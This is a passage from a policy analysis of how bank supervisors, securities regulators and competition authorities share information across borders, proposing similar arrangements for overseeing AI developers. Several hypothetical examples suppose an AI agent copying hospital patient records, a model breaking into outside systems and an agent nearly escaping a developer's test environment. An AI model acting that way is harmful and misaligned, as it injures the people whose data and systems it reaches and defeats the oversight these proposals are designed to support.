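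The breakthrough came from outside the network of supervisors, when the New York County district attorney's office told the Federal Reserve in October 1990 about a new auditors' report. A Federal Reserve official read it at BCCI's London office in December and found more than $1 billion in nonperforming loans secured by CCAH shares. The Bank of England and other authorities closed BCCI on 5 July 1991, and 44 countries had shut its offices by the end of the month.

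A lead supervisor with a view of the whole group might have stopped the fraud earlier, but more information alone would not have been enough. The college knew about the bad loans at least two years before the closure. No member would take the blame if nobody followed them up, and each supervisor could reasonably hope that another would. In an extract from his report printed by The Independent, Bingham wrote that the Bank had missed messages it was given and the auditors had not put them plainly enough.

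The college can be partly defended. Anthony Nelson, a Treasury minister, told the Commons that the full scale of the fraud began to emerge only once BCCI had a single auditor and its supervisors had started meeting (Hansard, 1992). Corrigan and colleagues also stress that BCCI's top managers kept the incriminating files abroad, where even the auditors apparently could not see them. Given that, a determined lead supervisor might also have been fooled for years.

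The Basel Committee published *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* in 1992, a year after BCCI's closure. The key requirement was that any bank with branches abroad must have a home supervisor ready and able to supervise the whole group. The United States had already passed a similar law in 1991, which barred foreign banks that lacked consolidated home supervision or would not give American supervisors the information they wanted. A bank organized like BCCI could now lose access to the American market.

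### How a college works now

The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014) are guidelines for how a college should run. Most colleges do not take decisions, but EU law requires supervisors to work towards joint decisions on matters such as how much capital a bank must hold.

The home supervisor convenes the college. It designs the structure, sets the agenda, sends papers before meetings, records what members agreed to do and keeps the contact list up to date. It also decides whom to invite, which is difficult because members tend to share less as a college gets bigger. Many colleges therefore have two layers. A core college contains the few supervisors responsible for the parts of the bank that take most of the risk, and may have only two members. A universal college includes more host supervisors, though not necessarily all of them.

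When deciding membership, the home supervisor should consider how much the bank matters in each host country, as well as the subsidiary's size within the bank. A subsidiary that is tiny by the bank's standards may hold a large share of a small country's deposits. If a host supervisor is left out and asks why, the home supervisor should explain.

Members share their risk assessments, important inspection findings, stress test results, audit highlights and news of any action against the bank. Capital and liquidity plans may go only to the core college. For the largest banks, the core college meets in person at least once a year and exchanges information between meetings by phone, email or secure website. One home supervisor sends the hosts a quarterly newsletter about the bank.

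Home and host supervisors are supposed to share information with each other. A host should tell the home supervisor about serious concerns with the local branch and, where possible, notify it before penalising the branch. Each supervisor should also judge how good the other's supervision is before relying on it. Home–host cooperation is one of the Core Principles, the Committee's general standard for bank supervision, last revised in 2024. The standard also asks hosts to hold foreign banks' local operations to the same rules as domestic banks.

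The confidentiality terms are usually in an MoU between two supervisors or an agreement for the particular college. The Committee's model terms contain four main promises:

- The recipient uses the information only for lawful supervisory purposes, and its staff are under a duty of secrecy.
- If a third party asks for the information, the recipient seeks the sender's agreement first, and the sender may attach conditions.
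- If a law compels disclosure, the recipient promptly tells the sender what it must release and why, and tries to protect the rest.
- Each side warns the other in advance about laws that could force it to disclose.

A supervisor should sign an information-sharing agreement only if the other country's law protects secrets as well as its own does and the other agency has a good record of keeping them. In 1991, Corrigan and colleagues told Congress that US supervisors could not promise confidentiality to foreign partners, who might therefore hold information back.

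Supervisors normally make requests in writing, but in an emergency they can ask in any form and confirm in writing later. The home supervisor also keeps an emergency contact list for briefing host supervisors that a crisis could affect. The Committee admits that the law may prevent the home supervisor from telling them much.

### Crisis management groups and Credit Suisse

The 2008 financial crisis tested colleges only a few years after many of them had become formal bodies. They were designed for banks that were still in business. When Lehman Brothers failed that September, its London arm, which depended on cash from New York, entered separate insolvency proceedings. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed in October, the British government used an anti-terrorism law to freeze its assets in the United Kingdom. A host authority that does not trust the home authority to protect local depositors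 has a strong reason to seize whatever assets it can.

Governments responded by adding crisis management groups. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, expects every bank of global importance to have one. Home and key host authorities sign an agreement specific to the bank that sets out who does what and what they will share. They then plan for the bank's resolution, an orderly way to handle its failure so that shareholders and creditors, not taxpayers, bear the losses. The college deals with the bank while it is healthy and the crisis group takes over as it nears failure, although the Basel Committee acknowledges that it is not always clear when the handover should happen.

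Credit Suisse was the first large test. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) reports that FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, began intensive work with the bank's crisis group in summer 2022, well before the worst withdrawals. In October, when clients were taking out as much as 12 to 15 billion Swiss francs a day, FINMA also brought in the core college. Over the following months, the crisis group's members saw two valuations of the bank, a resolution plan and the alternative of a merger. FINMA gave them English translations of its draft legal orders so that they could prepare to recognise the orders.

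The SEC and New York State's financial regulator joined the group late. FINMA invited them in November 2022, after the first wave of withdrawals, and the SEC took some time to join because its commissioners had to approve the group's agreements. The SEC's presence was important because the Swiss plan would have turned bonds into shares, and many of the bondholders were American. US law treats this conversion as a sale of securities, which must be registered or exempt, and the SEC cannot confirm an exemption in advance. FINMA believed it had found a way to comply, but SEC staff still saw legal difficulties.

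A second run on the bank began on 15 March 2023. On the morning of Saturday 18 March, the members received near-final documents for a resolution. FINMA also contacted supervisors in Asia and the Pacific, where markets would open first on Monday. On Sunday the Swiss authorities instead chose a takeover by UBS with government support. The foreign authorities had said they were ready to support a resolution, but the home country made the decision.

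The effects reached beyond the crisis group. As part of the takeover, the Swiss wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds of a type that many other banks also issue. Authorities including the Bank of England, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the EU's resolution board issued statements to calm the market for these bonds. The Financial Stability Board concluded that home authorities should keep more countries informed, including some that would feel only indirect effects.

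This was a great improvement on BCCI, because the main hosts knew months ahead that Credit Suisse might fail and what the Swiss might do about it. The source of this evidence is not independent, however, since the Board consulted the authorities involved and its own members approved the review. Credit Suisse also declined slowly enough for the group to translate documents and resolve legal problems. The same month, the Bank of England had less than 72 hours to deal with the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank, with little prior planning for that firm. Many AI incidents will leave even less time.

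### A college for one AI developer

An American developer such as OpenAI could have a college of its own. This sketch follows the banking design.

| Part | Bank college | College for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | Home supervisor | One US federal office, with access to the reports that states receive |
| Core members | Hosts of the bank's largest or riskiest operations | The EU's AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and a few hosts that can test models or rely heavily on them |
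| Wider members | Other hosts where the bank is important | Countries where the developer's models run hospitals, power grids or government services |
| Papers for everyone | General risk profile and news of supervisory work | Summaries of incidents and near misses, repairs and planned releases |
| Papers for the core | Detailed risk assessments; capital and liquidity plans | Detailed evaluation results, with the conditions of each test; flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
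| Emergency | Contact list, plus a crisis group for the largest banks | Phone lines staffed day and night, plus a crisis group that includes cybersecurity agencies |

Most of this needs no treaty and little money. The two layers suit AI well, because a hospital regulator needs to know that a model is breaking into computer systems but not how to reproduce the attack. Requiring host authorities to inform the home authority is also useful. After the Hugging Face breach, a college would have given Brussels an obvious office to call in the United States.

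Choosing that office would be hard, because the American institute that tests models, the defence undersecretary designing the federal reporting process and California's emergency office each see a different part of a developer's record. BCCI's supervisors were in a similar position, although a developer headquartered in San Francisco has a much clearer home country than BCCI did. If the federal government does not make one office responsible for the whole record, a college could meet regularly while each member assumes another is following up.

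The larger differences are in the authorities' power over firms. A bank needs a licence to open a branch abroad, and before granting one, the host supervisor can ask the home supervisor whether the bank obeys the law and has sound controls. An AI developer can reach users in a new country over the internet without asking anyone there for permission. If it publishes the model's weights, users can keep running copies whatever the authorities later decide.

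Bank supervisors can also inspect firms on site. The Bank of England found out where BCCI's real head office was by spending a week inside the firm. Most AI institutes lack this power, so a home institute might convene a college but have little information to share with it. The AI Office may be the most valuable member, even though it is a host, because it can demand documents.

Finally, hosts can restrict or expel a foreign bank, which gives both the bank and its home supervisor a reason to be open with them. The AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power to demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. A small country could try to block a model, but its own businesses would lose access and the developer might hardly notice the lost revenue. Its best chance of getting any information may be a formal place in the wider college, under membership rules that the convener must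 apply to everyone.

Those rules should give the developer no say over membership. Naqvi's objection in 1988 shows why a firm should not help choose who hears about its problems. The developer's engineers should still attend some meetings, as bankers do, because they can explain an incident better than anyone.

A college also follows only one firm, but a fault in one developer's AI model may be present in its rivals' models too. If every leading developer had its own college, largely the same officials would attend all of them, and small institutes would struggle to keep up. It would make sense for the colleges to share one secretariat and one set of confidentiality terms, and to hold joint sessions on problems that several developers have in common. The terms would have to let officials use what they learn about one company when they question another, which developers are likely to resist.

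## Securities regulators and requests under a common memorandum

A supervisory college suits agencies that already know which firm they need to discuss, but securities regulators often do not. An insider can trade through an account in almost any country, so the agency that needs evidence may never have dealt with the agency that can get it. IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002) gives regulators common terms for requesting evidence from each other.

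IOSCO cannot order a regulator to share information. It is a non-profit organisation based in Spain, and it was not created by treaty and has no formal status in international law, according to *The Power and Influence of IOSCO* (2015). Its memorandum creates no legal obligations. Before 2002, some regulators had signed many bilateral memoranda of understanding, which proved cumbersome to use, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*. Covering every pair among today's roughly 130 signatories would take more than 8,000 bilateral memoranda.

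### One request from start to finish

Suppose the AMF, the French securities regulator, notices that someone bought a large block of shares in a French company two days before a takeover bid pushed up the price. The order came through a broker in Singapore, on behalf of a company the AMF doesn't know. The AMF suspects insider dealing (trading on important information that the public does not have), but it has no power to make a Singaporean broker name the customer.

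The AMF writes to the contact office that Singapore's regulator has listed under the memorandum. It describes the trades, the French laws the trader may have broken, the records it wants and how those records would help. It also includes anything that might help find the records, such as an account number, and asks for special care if the broker might tip off the customer. In an emergency, the AMF can telephone first and send a signed request afterwards.

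Singapore may refuse on four grounds:

- answering would break its own law;
- it has already started criminal proceedings against the same people over the same facts, or has already punished them;
- the request does not follow the memorandum;
- answering would harm the public interest or an essential national interest.

If it refuses, it has to give reasons and consult the AMF. It cannot refuse because the trade would have been legal in Singapore.

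If Singapore agrees, it hands over what it has on file and requires the broker and the bank to produce the rest. The records should let the AMF reconstruct each trade, including the amount, time and price, the broker who handled it, and the money that moved in and out of the accounts. They should also identify whoever really owns or controls the account, which matters most when the customer is a shell company. Singapore's officials can also question witnesses under their own procedures, and a French official may attend and suggest questions if local law allows it.

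The AMF may then use the evidence for the purpose it stated and for closely related ones, including a public enforcement case or help with a criminal prosecution. For anything else, such as helping the tax authorities, it needs Singapore's consent. Both agencies keep the request and its contents confidential. If a French court orders the AMF to release the material, the AMF must tell Singapore before it complies and must raise any available legal objections. IOSCO's terms give the trader no right to block the request or suppress the evidence, although ordinary law in either country may.

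These terms are more specific than the model terms for bank colleges because the parties may not know each other. The 2002 memorandum sets no deadline for an answer, which is an obvious weakness.

### The entry test

IOSCO makes each applicant prove its legal powers before it can sign the memorandum, because an agency cannot keep a promise to share bank records if its own law forbids it. The applicant answers nine questions and attaches the relevant laws. It must show that it can obtain trading, bank and ownership records, take statements, and give all of this to a foreign regulator even when it has no interest in the case itself. It must also show that firms have to keep the records, normally for five years, and that its staff face penalties for leaks.

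One question, on bank secrecy, requires the applicant to list every secrecy or blocking law that might stop it from helping and to explain how it can help anyway. The question was bound to trouble any country that had attracted foreign deposits by promising secrecy.

Other members review each application through one of seven verification teams, made up of officials with experience of enforcement and cross-border cases. The team studies the applicant's answers and questions the applicant, often more than once. It reports to a screening group, which makes a recommendation to three IOSCO chairs, who decide. Officials with a conflict of interest stand aside, and an applicant can comment on the draft report and ask IOSCO's board to review a refusal. The process takes several months. The reviewers are not experts in the applicant's law, according to IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so the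 applicant has to explain it to them.

The reviewers check only whether the applicant has the legal authority to cooperate, so an agency that has this authority but does not intend to answer requests could pass. IOSCO relies on later complaints to deal with such agencies. All the signatories form a monitoring group, which can recommend a peer review, public notice of a breach, suspension or expulsion. A handbook that took effect in October 2024 set timeframes for handling these cases.

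### The second list and the pressure to change the law

Many regulators failed the test at first. IOSCO told them which powers they lacked and invited them to join a second list, for members that had committed to seeking those powers. A regulator on this list cannot make requests under the memorandum. But a place on the list is some evidence of good faith, and many agencies consider how cooperative a foreign regulator is before they help it.

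The second list also helped regulators in their own countries. A securities regulator usually cannot change its own statute and has to persuade a finance ministry and a parliament to do it. A written finding from foreign colleagues that the regulator lacks a specific power is a better argument than its own wish for more authority. IOSCO suggests that members use the process this way and lets each country decide how to write the change into law.

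South Korea and Uruguay both moved up from the second list after closing the gaps reviewers had found, DerivSource reported in 2010. In 2005, IOSCO had set a goal for all its eligible members to qualify or commit to qualifying. By January 2010, 96 per cent of the 115 had done so, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Completes Global Framework To Fight Against Cross-Border Market Abuse* (2010). But members made commitments much more readily than they changed their laws. Later that year, 67 jurisdictions had qualified, while 43 had been screened and still had legal obstacles to remove, Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross-border market misconduct* reported.

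IOSCO then published the names of members that had not signed, among them Chile, Indonesia, the Philippines, Russia, Vietnam and Argentina, which sat on IOSCO's board. Markets Media's *Global market abuse enforcement drive ramped up as Iosco shames regulators* reported 93 signatories at that point. A 2013 resolution went further and gradually limited non-signatories' nominations for IOSCO leadership posts, their seats on committees and their votes.

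*IOSCO adopts stick over carrot approach towards non-cooperative regulators*, by the law firm Freshfields, predicted that regulators outside the memorandum would become more isolated, that companies and investors from their countries might find it harder to enter some markets, and that more of these countries would amend their data privacy laws.

The resolution's effect is hard to judge. Markets Media reported that Vietnam signed in 2013, bringing the total to 97 of 125 eligible members, but Vietnam must have begun its application and any change in its law well before. The total had also risen by 30 in the three years before the resolution, and it took another eleven years to rise by 33 more, partly because the regulators left in 2013 had the hardest laws to change. Still, at the end of 2024 only seven of IOSCO's ordinary members had not signed, and six of those were on the second list. A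 securities regulator must now sign to qualify for ordinary membership.

This is the best evidence from any of the three systems that an informal network can change national law. The sanctions were mild, and no court enforced them. But IOSCO was asking for help catching fraudsters, a goal most governments were willing to say they supported, and a country that stayed outside risked a reputation for sheltering fraudsters.

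### How much regulators use it

The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year, and Mondo Visione reports 56 exchanges of information for 2003. The yearly number reached 526 in 2006 and 6,359 in 2024, according to IOSCO's annual report for 2024. By then, 130 of 157 eligible members had signed, so the 2024 total averaged about 49 exchanges per signatory, or almost one a week. IOSCO's work programme for 2026 puts the number of signatories at 131, and Belize joined in May, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026).

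The growth in requests is good evidence that the procedure works, because regulators would be unlikely to send thousands a year if their partners usually ignored them. It is weaker evidence of how well the procedure works, since the totals do not show how many requests were refused, how long answers took or how many led to a case. Economists have had to look for the memorandum's effects in market data instead.

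### The Enhanced Memorandum

Fraud changed after 2002, and so did the evidence of it. IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016), which opened for applications in 2017 and goes by the abbreviation EMMoU, requires signatories to have more powers:

- to obtain audit work papers, which are the notes and evidence behind an auditor's opinion;
- to compel a witness to turn up for an interview, though not to answer questions;
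- to freeze assets for a foreign regulator, or at least explain how it can get them frozen;
- to obtain telephone and internet records that show who contacted whom and when, and any recordings that regulated firms keep of their own calls.

A regulator that lacks only the last of these can join a lower tier. The Enhanced Memorandum also requires an agency to acknowledge a request within seven working days and to report on its progress within seven working days of being asked.

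Far fewer regulators have joined the enhanced memorandum. Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025) reports that three new signatories in May 2025 brought the total to 30. *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page that Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, updated in December 2025, lists Australia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in the lower tier. Even some rich countries with experienced regulators have not given them access to telephone records.

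IOSCO set up a working group to find out why members were applying more slowly than expected, and says that applications have since increased. Part of the reason for the slow pace is surely that the new powers are more controversial. A parliament may accept that a securities regulator should see brokers' records but not want it to see telephone records showing who called whom.

The incentives to join are also much weaker than those for the original memorandum. IOSCO's *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that there is no deadline for joining, no sanction for staying out, and no second list for regulators that still need new laws. An agency that has signed only the 2002 memorandum may even receive some of the extra help, because signatories promise each other the "fullest assistance permissible" and one with wider powers may choose to use them. A regulator can therefore gain something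 from its partners' new laws without persuading its own parliament to pass any. The contrast suggests that the screening, the second list and the penalties together produced most of the legal change under the first memorandum, and that a better text alone attracts mainly regulators that already have the necessary powers.

### China's audit papers

The longest dispute over this kind of information was between the United States and China. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect every firm that audits companies listed in the United States, wherever the firm is based. China would not let the inspectors in because its government regarded the audit papers as a matter of sovereignty and a possible source of state secrets. Auditors in China feared prosecution if they handed the papers over.

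China's securities regulator, the CSRC, signed the 2002 memorandum in 2007, but this did not settle whether it had to share audit papers. Audit papers are not among the records the memorandum lists by name, and the CSRC could cite two of the memorandum's accepted grounds for refusal, domestic law and essential national interest. Routine inspections of auditors also fit poorly under the memorandum, which is meant for investigating suspected violations of securities law.

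In 2011 the SEC demanded that Deloitte's Shanghai firm hand over its papers on Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese software company the SEC suspected of fraud. Deloitte replied that Chinese law forbade it to comply. The SEC then brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of five large accounting networks. In 2014 an SEC judge ordered a six-month ban on four of them, but the ban never took effect, and in 2015 the four settled for $500,000 each. The PCAOB had signed its own MoU with the Chinese authorities in 2013, covering documents for investigations, but it later complained that it still could not get documents and testimony in time.

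In 2020, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented roughly $300 million of sales. Congress then passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law that December. It bans trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB has been unable to inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years. About 200 companies, including Alibaba, faced removal from American markets.

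In August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. It let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete audit papers and interview the auditors. The CSRC described the deal differently, stressing that the papers would pass through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. More than 30 inspectors worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks, and in December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. It found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it examined.

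The 2022 protocol, like the MoU that had disappointed the PCAOB in 2013, was an agreement between agencies rather than a treaty. The main difference was that if China refused, its companies now stood to lose access to the world's largest capital market by a known date, under a law that American officials could not waive as a favour. Few other countries could make such a threat, and even the United States took twenty years to get what it wanted. Hong Kong has since joined the Enhanced Memorandum, which covers audit papers, but mainland China is not a signatory.

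### Requests after an AI incident

IOSCO's procedure would suit the investigation of an AI incident that has left a trace. Suppose a hospital in Spain finds that an intruder has copied patient records, and the evidence points to an AI agent running on an American developer's model. A Spanish authority could send an American office the facts, the times, the network addresses and its reason for asking. The American office would obtain the AI equivalents of a broker's records: who held the account, which version of the model it used, what instructions the agent received and what it did. The Spanish authority could use these records to repair the damage and pursue whoever was responsible, but would need consent to use them for another purpose, such as a competition case against the developer.

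The rule that a regulator cannot refuse a partner's request because the conduct is legal in its own jurisdiction would be especially valuable. For example, California officials did not count the Hugging Face breach as a reportable incident, but under IOSCO's terms they could not refuse a request from Brussels about it for that reason.

Most AI institutes would fail an entry test like IOSCO's because they cannot compel developers to provide information. IOSCO partly solves this problem by letting an applicant rely on another public body in its country that has the power. Under the Enhanced Memorandum, that body must act promptly, reliably and confidentially, and must not judge the merits of the foreign investigation. Under a similar rule, an AI institute could apply together with a cybersecurity agency or a prosecutor.

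Institutes without such a partner could go on a second list that records the legal powers they lack. The list would be long at first, as IOSCO's was, and some of the missing powers would require AI disclosure laws that parliaments have not yet passed. But a finding by foreign peers might help an institute ask for those powers. Other members would also learn what a partner cannot deliver before they rely on it.

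A request may also fail because the records no longer exist. Financial firms must keep theirs for years, but an AI developer may delete its logs after a few weeks to save money or protect its customers' privacy. A request that arrives after the deletion will produce nothing, however willing the home authority is to help. This further supports Kara's proposal that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve.

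The audit dispute also suggests that an AI memorandum would probably carry incident evidence fairly well but capability information badly, at least between rivals. A home government could easily cite national interest to refuse to share anything about its most capable models, and detailed evaluation results are at least as sensitive as audit papers. The account records of one hacker are much less sensitive.

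A host government might still make access to its market depend on cooperation. The SEC and the AMF did something similar on friendly terms in October 2026, when they agreed to share information about cross-border investment firms. EconoTimes' *SEC and French AMF agree framework for cross-border fund supervision* (2026) reports that the SEC said it would process registration applications from French asset managers under the arrangement. The European Union could bargain this way with an AI developer's home government, but a small country could not.

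### Warnings that nobody can request

Requests do not work for warnings, because an authority cannot ask about something it does not know exists. In the example above, the AMF asked about a trade it had seen on its own market. A foreign authority does not see an agent nearly escape from a developer's test environment, or a tester discover that an unreleased model can help to attack a power grid. It therefore has no reason to send a request and no facts to include in one.

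A clause in IOSCO's memorandum commits signatories to make "all reasonable efforts" to send each other useful information without being asked. But the sender decides what is useful, and no one else can tell if it fails to share something. IOSCO's screening group wrote guidance on unsolicited assistance in 2024, more than twenty years after the clause came into use, which suggests that members needed encouragement. The annual report gives a single total for all exchanges, so it is unclear how often members share information unasked.

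This process can also be too slow for an AI incident. Seven working days to acknowledge a letter is reasonable when the evidence is a bank record that will still exist next year, but an AI agent moving through hospital networks could do most of its damage before the acknowledgement arrived.

Securities regulators have run into a similar limit with cryptocurrency firms, most of which operate worldwide and need continuous oversight as well as occasional investigation. According to Mondo Visione, IOSCO's October 2025 review found that cross-border cooperation remained fairly limited and recommended considering better ways to cooperate outside enforcement.

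An AI network would therefore need a separate rule for warnings that left the sender less choice. If a developer reported that a model had broken into outside systems, for example, the home authority might have to send every member a short notice within a day that named the model and the type of failure but left out anything that would help an attacker. A host authority whose hospitals used that model would then know enough to make a detailed request.

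## Competition authorities and exchange with the firm's consent

Even a detailed request for records will fail if the law forbids the agency that holds them from sharing them. Competition authorities face this problem in many of their joint cases, and they usually solve it by asking the firm for permission.

### What officials may say without permission

Two authorities reviewing the same merger can tell each other a good deal. The Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice (2015), which share antitrust enforcement in the United States, describe a category of "agency non-public" information in their guidance on waivers. No statute stops them from disclosing this information, but they normally keep it confidential. It includes whether they have opened an investigation and what their staff think about the market, the likely harm to competition and possible remedies.

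Confidentiality laws generally bar officials from showing a foreign authority a firm's price lists, customer contracts and strategy papers, or even discussing them. An official in Washington can tell a colleague in Brussels that she expects a merger to raise prices, but she can't show him the internal email that convinced her. Authorities have their own reasons for keeping this rule, since firms disclose more when they trust an authority to keep their secrets, according to a joint study by the OECD and the International Competition Network (OECD/ICN, 2021).

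The ICN helps officials find each other and ask for consent in a standard way, but it does not handle case files. It provides contact lists, recommended practices and a model merger waiver that it published in 2005. When OECD/ICN asked members which of the ICN's cooperation products were most useful, they ranked these highest.

### A waiver in a merger

Competition authorities want to compare evidence when they are reviewing the same deal. Australia's competition authority, the European Commission and the US Department of Justice, for example, all reviewed Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker company Fitbit at the same time, according to Clayton Utz's *The Five Eyes look to enhance antitrust sharing and co-operation*. A firm under review can consent to such an exchange by granting a waiver.

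The firm may offer a waiver or an authority may ask for one, preferably early, while the authorities are still working out what harm the deal might do. The firm then signs a separate letter to each authority, because each letter covers only the information that authority holds. A competitor or customer that has supplied evidence has to sign its own waiver before the authorities can share that evidence.

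The American text, the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's *Model Waiver of Confidentiality*, is two pages long and names one investigation and the foreign authorities that may receive information. It covers documents, data, testimony and proposed remedies, as well as the agency's own analyses based on them. It doesn't allow disclosure to anyone else. The American agencies also promise not to seek material from abroad that US legal privilege protects, such as a lawyer's advice. If someone requests the firm's information under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency will claim every exemption that applies.

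The waiver does not narrowly limit how agencies can use the information. An American agency treats a document from a foreign authority as if the agency had requested it directly from the firm. The foreign authority applies its own law to protect what it receives, so the firm needs to know that law before signing. In practice, officials mostly talk and only sometimes exchange documents.

Merging firms usually agree because they want to close the deal. With a waiver, they can discuss a remedy with several authorities at once and avoid selling one factory to satisfy the European Commission and another to satisfy the American agencies. The American agencies say that refusing a waiver will not prejudice the outcome but may affect timing and raise the risk of inconsistent decisions, which puts pressure on a firm with a closing date to agree. Freshfields' *EU-UK competition cooperation agreement*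 notes that businesses have found requests for waivers hard to resist.

Authorities that cooperate still make their own decisions. In December 2020 the European Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit after Google promised, among other things, not to use Europeans' Fitbit health data for advertising. Less than a week later, the Australian authority rejected similar promises.

### Why a firm that confesses may refuse

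A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors, for example to fix prices. Authorities uncover many cartels through leniency, which spares a member some or all of its punishment if it confesses and supplies evidence. The confession helps the firm only with the authority that grants leniency, and authorities elsewhere could use the same document to convict it.

According to ICN guidance quoted by OECD/ICN, firms that have applied for leniency fear damages claims from customers who paid too much, new cases in countries where they have not applied, and retaliation from other cartel members. A merging firm that refuses a waiver risks delay, whereas a firm that has confessed may have good reason to want other authorities to move slowly.

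The ICN's *Leniency waiver templates and explanatory note* (2014) offers two versions of the waiver. A procedural waiver lets authorities coordinate their steps, such as searching offices in several countries on the same morning so that evidence isn't destroyed. A full waiver also lets them discuss what the firm confessed. An applicant unsure how far to trust the other authorities can sign the procedural waiver first and decide on the full one later.

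### How the European network protects a confession

The European Competition Network links the European Commission with the national competition authorities of EU member states. Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003 lets its members send each other evidence, including confidential information, without asking the firm, and use what they receive. Under Article 11, a national authority must tell the Commission about a case before or immediately after its first formal investigative step, and may also tell the other national authorities.

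Italy relied on Article 12 in a case about the prices of old cancer drugs. The Irish authority inspected two Dublin companies in the Aspen pharmaceutical group at Italy's request and sent the documents to the Italian authority (OECD/ICN report). Italy fined the group about €5 million in 2016.

Article 12 also lets the recipient use the evidence only to enforce competition law, and only on the subject for which the sender collected it. It further restricts using the evidence to punish individuals. The recipient cannot use it to send anyone to prison if the sender's law has no similar penalty.

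These limits alone would not reassure a firm that had confessed to one authority, since every other member could still use the confession to fine it. The Commission added more protection in a 2004 notice:

- A member that learns of a leniency case through Article 11 may not use that information to open its own investigation.
- A member may send the confession itself to another only if the firm consents, with narrow exceptions. One is that the firm has also applied to the recipient for leniency in the same case. Another is that the recipient promises in writing not to use the material, or anything it finds as a result, to punish the firm or its staff.

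The notice isn't legislation, so national authorities signed statements that they would follow it. Even a network with a strong legal gateway therefore needed an informal promise to keep firms confessing. A 2014 directive forbids courts in member states to order disclosure of leniency statements to private claimants, but it cannot bind American courts.

### How rarely authorities can share without consent

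Outside such regional systems, authorities have signed many agreements to cooperate but few that let them exchange a firm's secrets. OECD/ICN counted at least 180 memoranda between competition authorities by April 2017. Before 2013, only one agreement devoted to competition, between the United States and Australia, allowed them to exchange such secrets.

That agreement rests on the US Congress' *International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act of 1994*, which lets the two American agencies give evidence to foreign authorities that will do the same for them. The Federal Register (1999) published the text of the agreement with Australia. More than two decades later, OECD/ICN found that the United States had made no other agreement under the Act. The Act also excludes the documents that firms must file before a merger, so merger reviews still depend heavily on waivers.

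The European Union was similarly slow. Its first four competition agreements, with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea, excluded the exchange of evidence, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of an Agreement* (2012). An agreement with Switzerland, signed in 2013, was the first to allow it. According to the Commission's press release *Competition*, both authorities must be investigating the same or related conduct, the recipient may use the evidence only to enforce competition law, and nobody may use it to punish individuals.

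In 2020 the competition authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the *Multilateral Mutual Assistance and Cooperation Framework for Competition Authorities* (US Department of Justice). It is not legally binding, and it covers confidential information only where the law or a waiver already permits disclosure. Its main contribution is a model agreement that members may use as a basis for later ones. Under the model, an authority would try to give a first response to a request within 14 days.

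A binding treaty does not necessarily allow more sharing than a network of regulators. The United Kingdom left the European network when it left the EU, and the two sides signed a new competition agreement in February 2026 that lets them share less than they could as members of the network. The agreement, published in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Cooperation on the Application of their Respective Competition Laws* (2026), does not require any authority to share information. Where domestic law does not already allow sharing, the authorities need the firm's written consent.

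### What the survey of authorities found

The joint study drew on a 2019 survey of 62 authorities, which OECD/ICN asked to rate the obstacles to cooperation. Of those that answered, 61 per cent gave high importance to legal limits and 45 per cent to missing waivers. Low willingness to cooperate (39 per cent) and a lack of time or resources (38 per cent) came next, ahead of lack of trust (30 per cent). Almost none considered time zones an important obstacle. Only seven authorities said they could share confidential information outside a regional network without a waiver, one more than in 2012. Some that had this power seldom used it if they could get a waiver.

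Waivers seemed easy to obtain. About 60 per cent of authorities had no difficulty, 17 per cent had some, and the rest had no experience with them. But only 25 of the 43 authorities that could use waivers actively sought them, and those with difficulties mentioned firms that would not sign while under investigation for anticompetitive conduct. The high success rate probably reflects which firms authorities ask. Two-thirds of authorities had obtained waivers and exchanged business information in merger cases, compared with half in cartel cases and a third in cases about the conduct of a single firm.

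More than half of the ICN's members did not reply to the survey, and 58 per cent of those that did were European. Its results may therefore make cooperation look easier than it is for a small authority in Africa or Asia.

### A standing waiver for an AI developer

Suppose an American developer lets both the US government's institute and the UK's AI Security Institute test its unreleased models. A merger waiver covers one investigation. A standing waiver could cover every model for two years, so that nobody had to negotiate during an emergency. In plain words, it might say:

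1. Each institute may give the other anything it receives from the developer about its models, and anything its own staff find by testing them. This includes the conditions of each test, and any incidents or near misses during training, testing, internal use or public use.
2. The institutes may not exchange model weights, training methods, customers' conversations or legal advice. They may describe a dangerous capability but not give instructions for using it.
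3. Each institute may use the information to test models and to help its government protect the public. Neither may use it to penalise the developer or pass it to an agency for that purpose.
4. Any other onward transfer needs written consent from the developer and the institute that sent the information. If people are in immediate danger, an institute may issue a warning without technical details, and must tell the developer the same day.
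5. If a court or a public-records request seeks the information, the institute will tell the developer and the sender, and will claim every exemption the law allows.
6. An institute that discovers a leak or a wrongful use will report it to the developer and the sender at once.
7. The developer may hold back a particular document, but the institutes may tell each other that it has done so and what the document concerns.
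8. The developer may end the waiver on 90 days' notice. The waiver still applies to information the institutes received before then, and the duties of secrecy continue.

The rules on onward transfer and leaks follow the agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom. The ban on penalties is stricter than any term in the American merger waiver and draws on Europe's treatment of confessions. The right to reveal that a document is missing is new, and it lets the other institute ask about that document.

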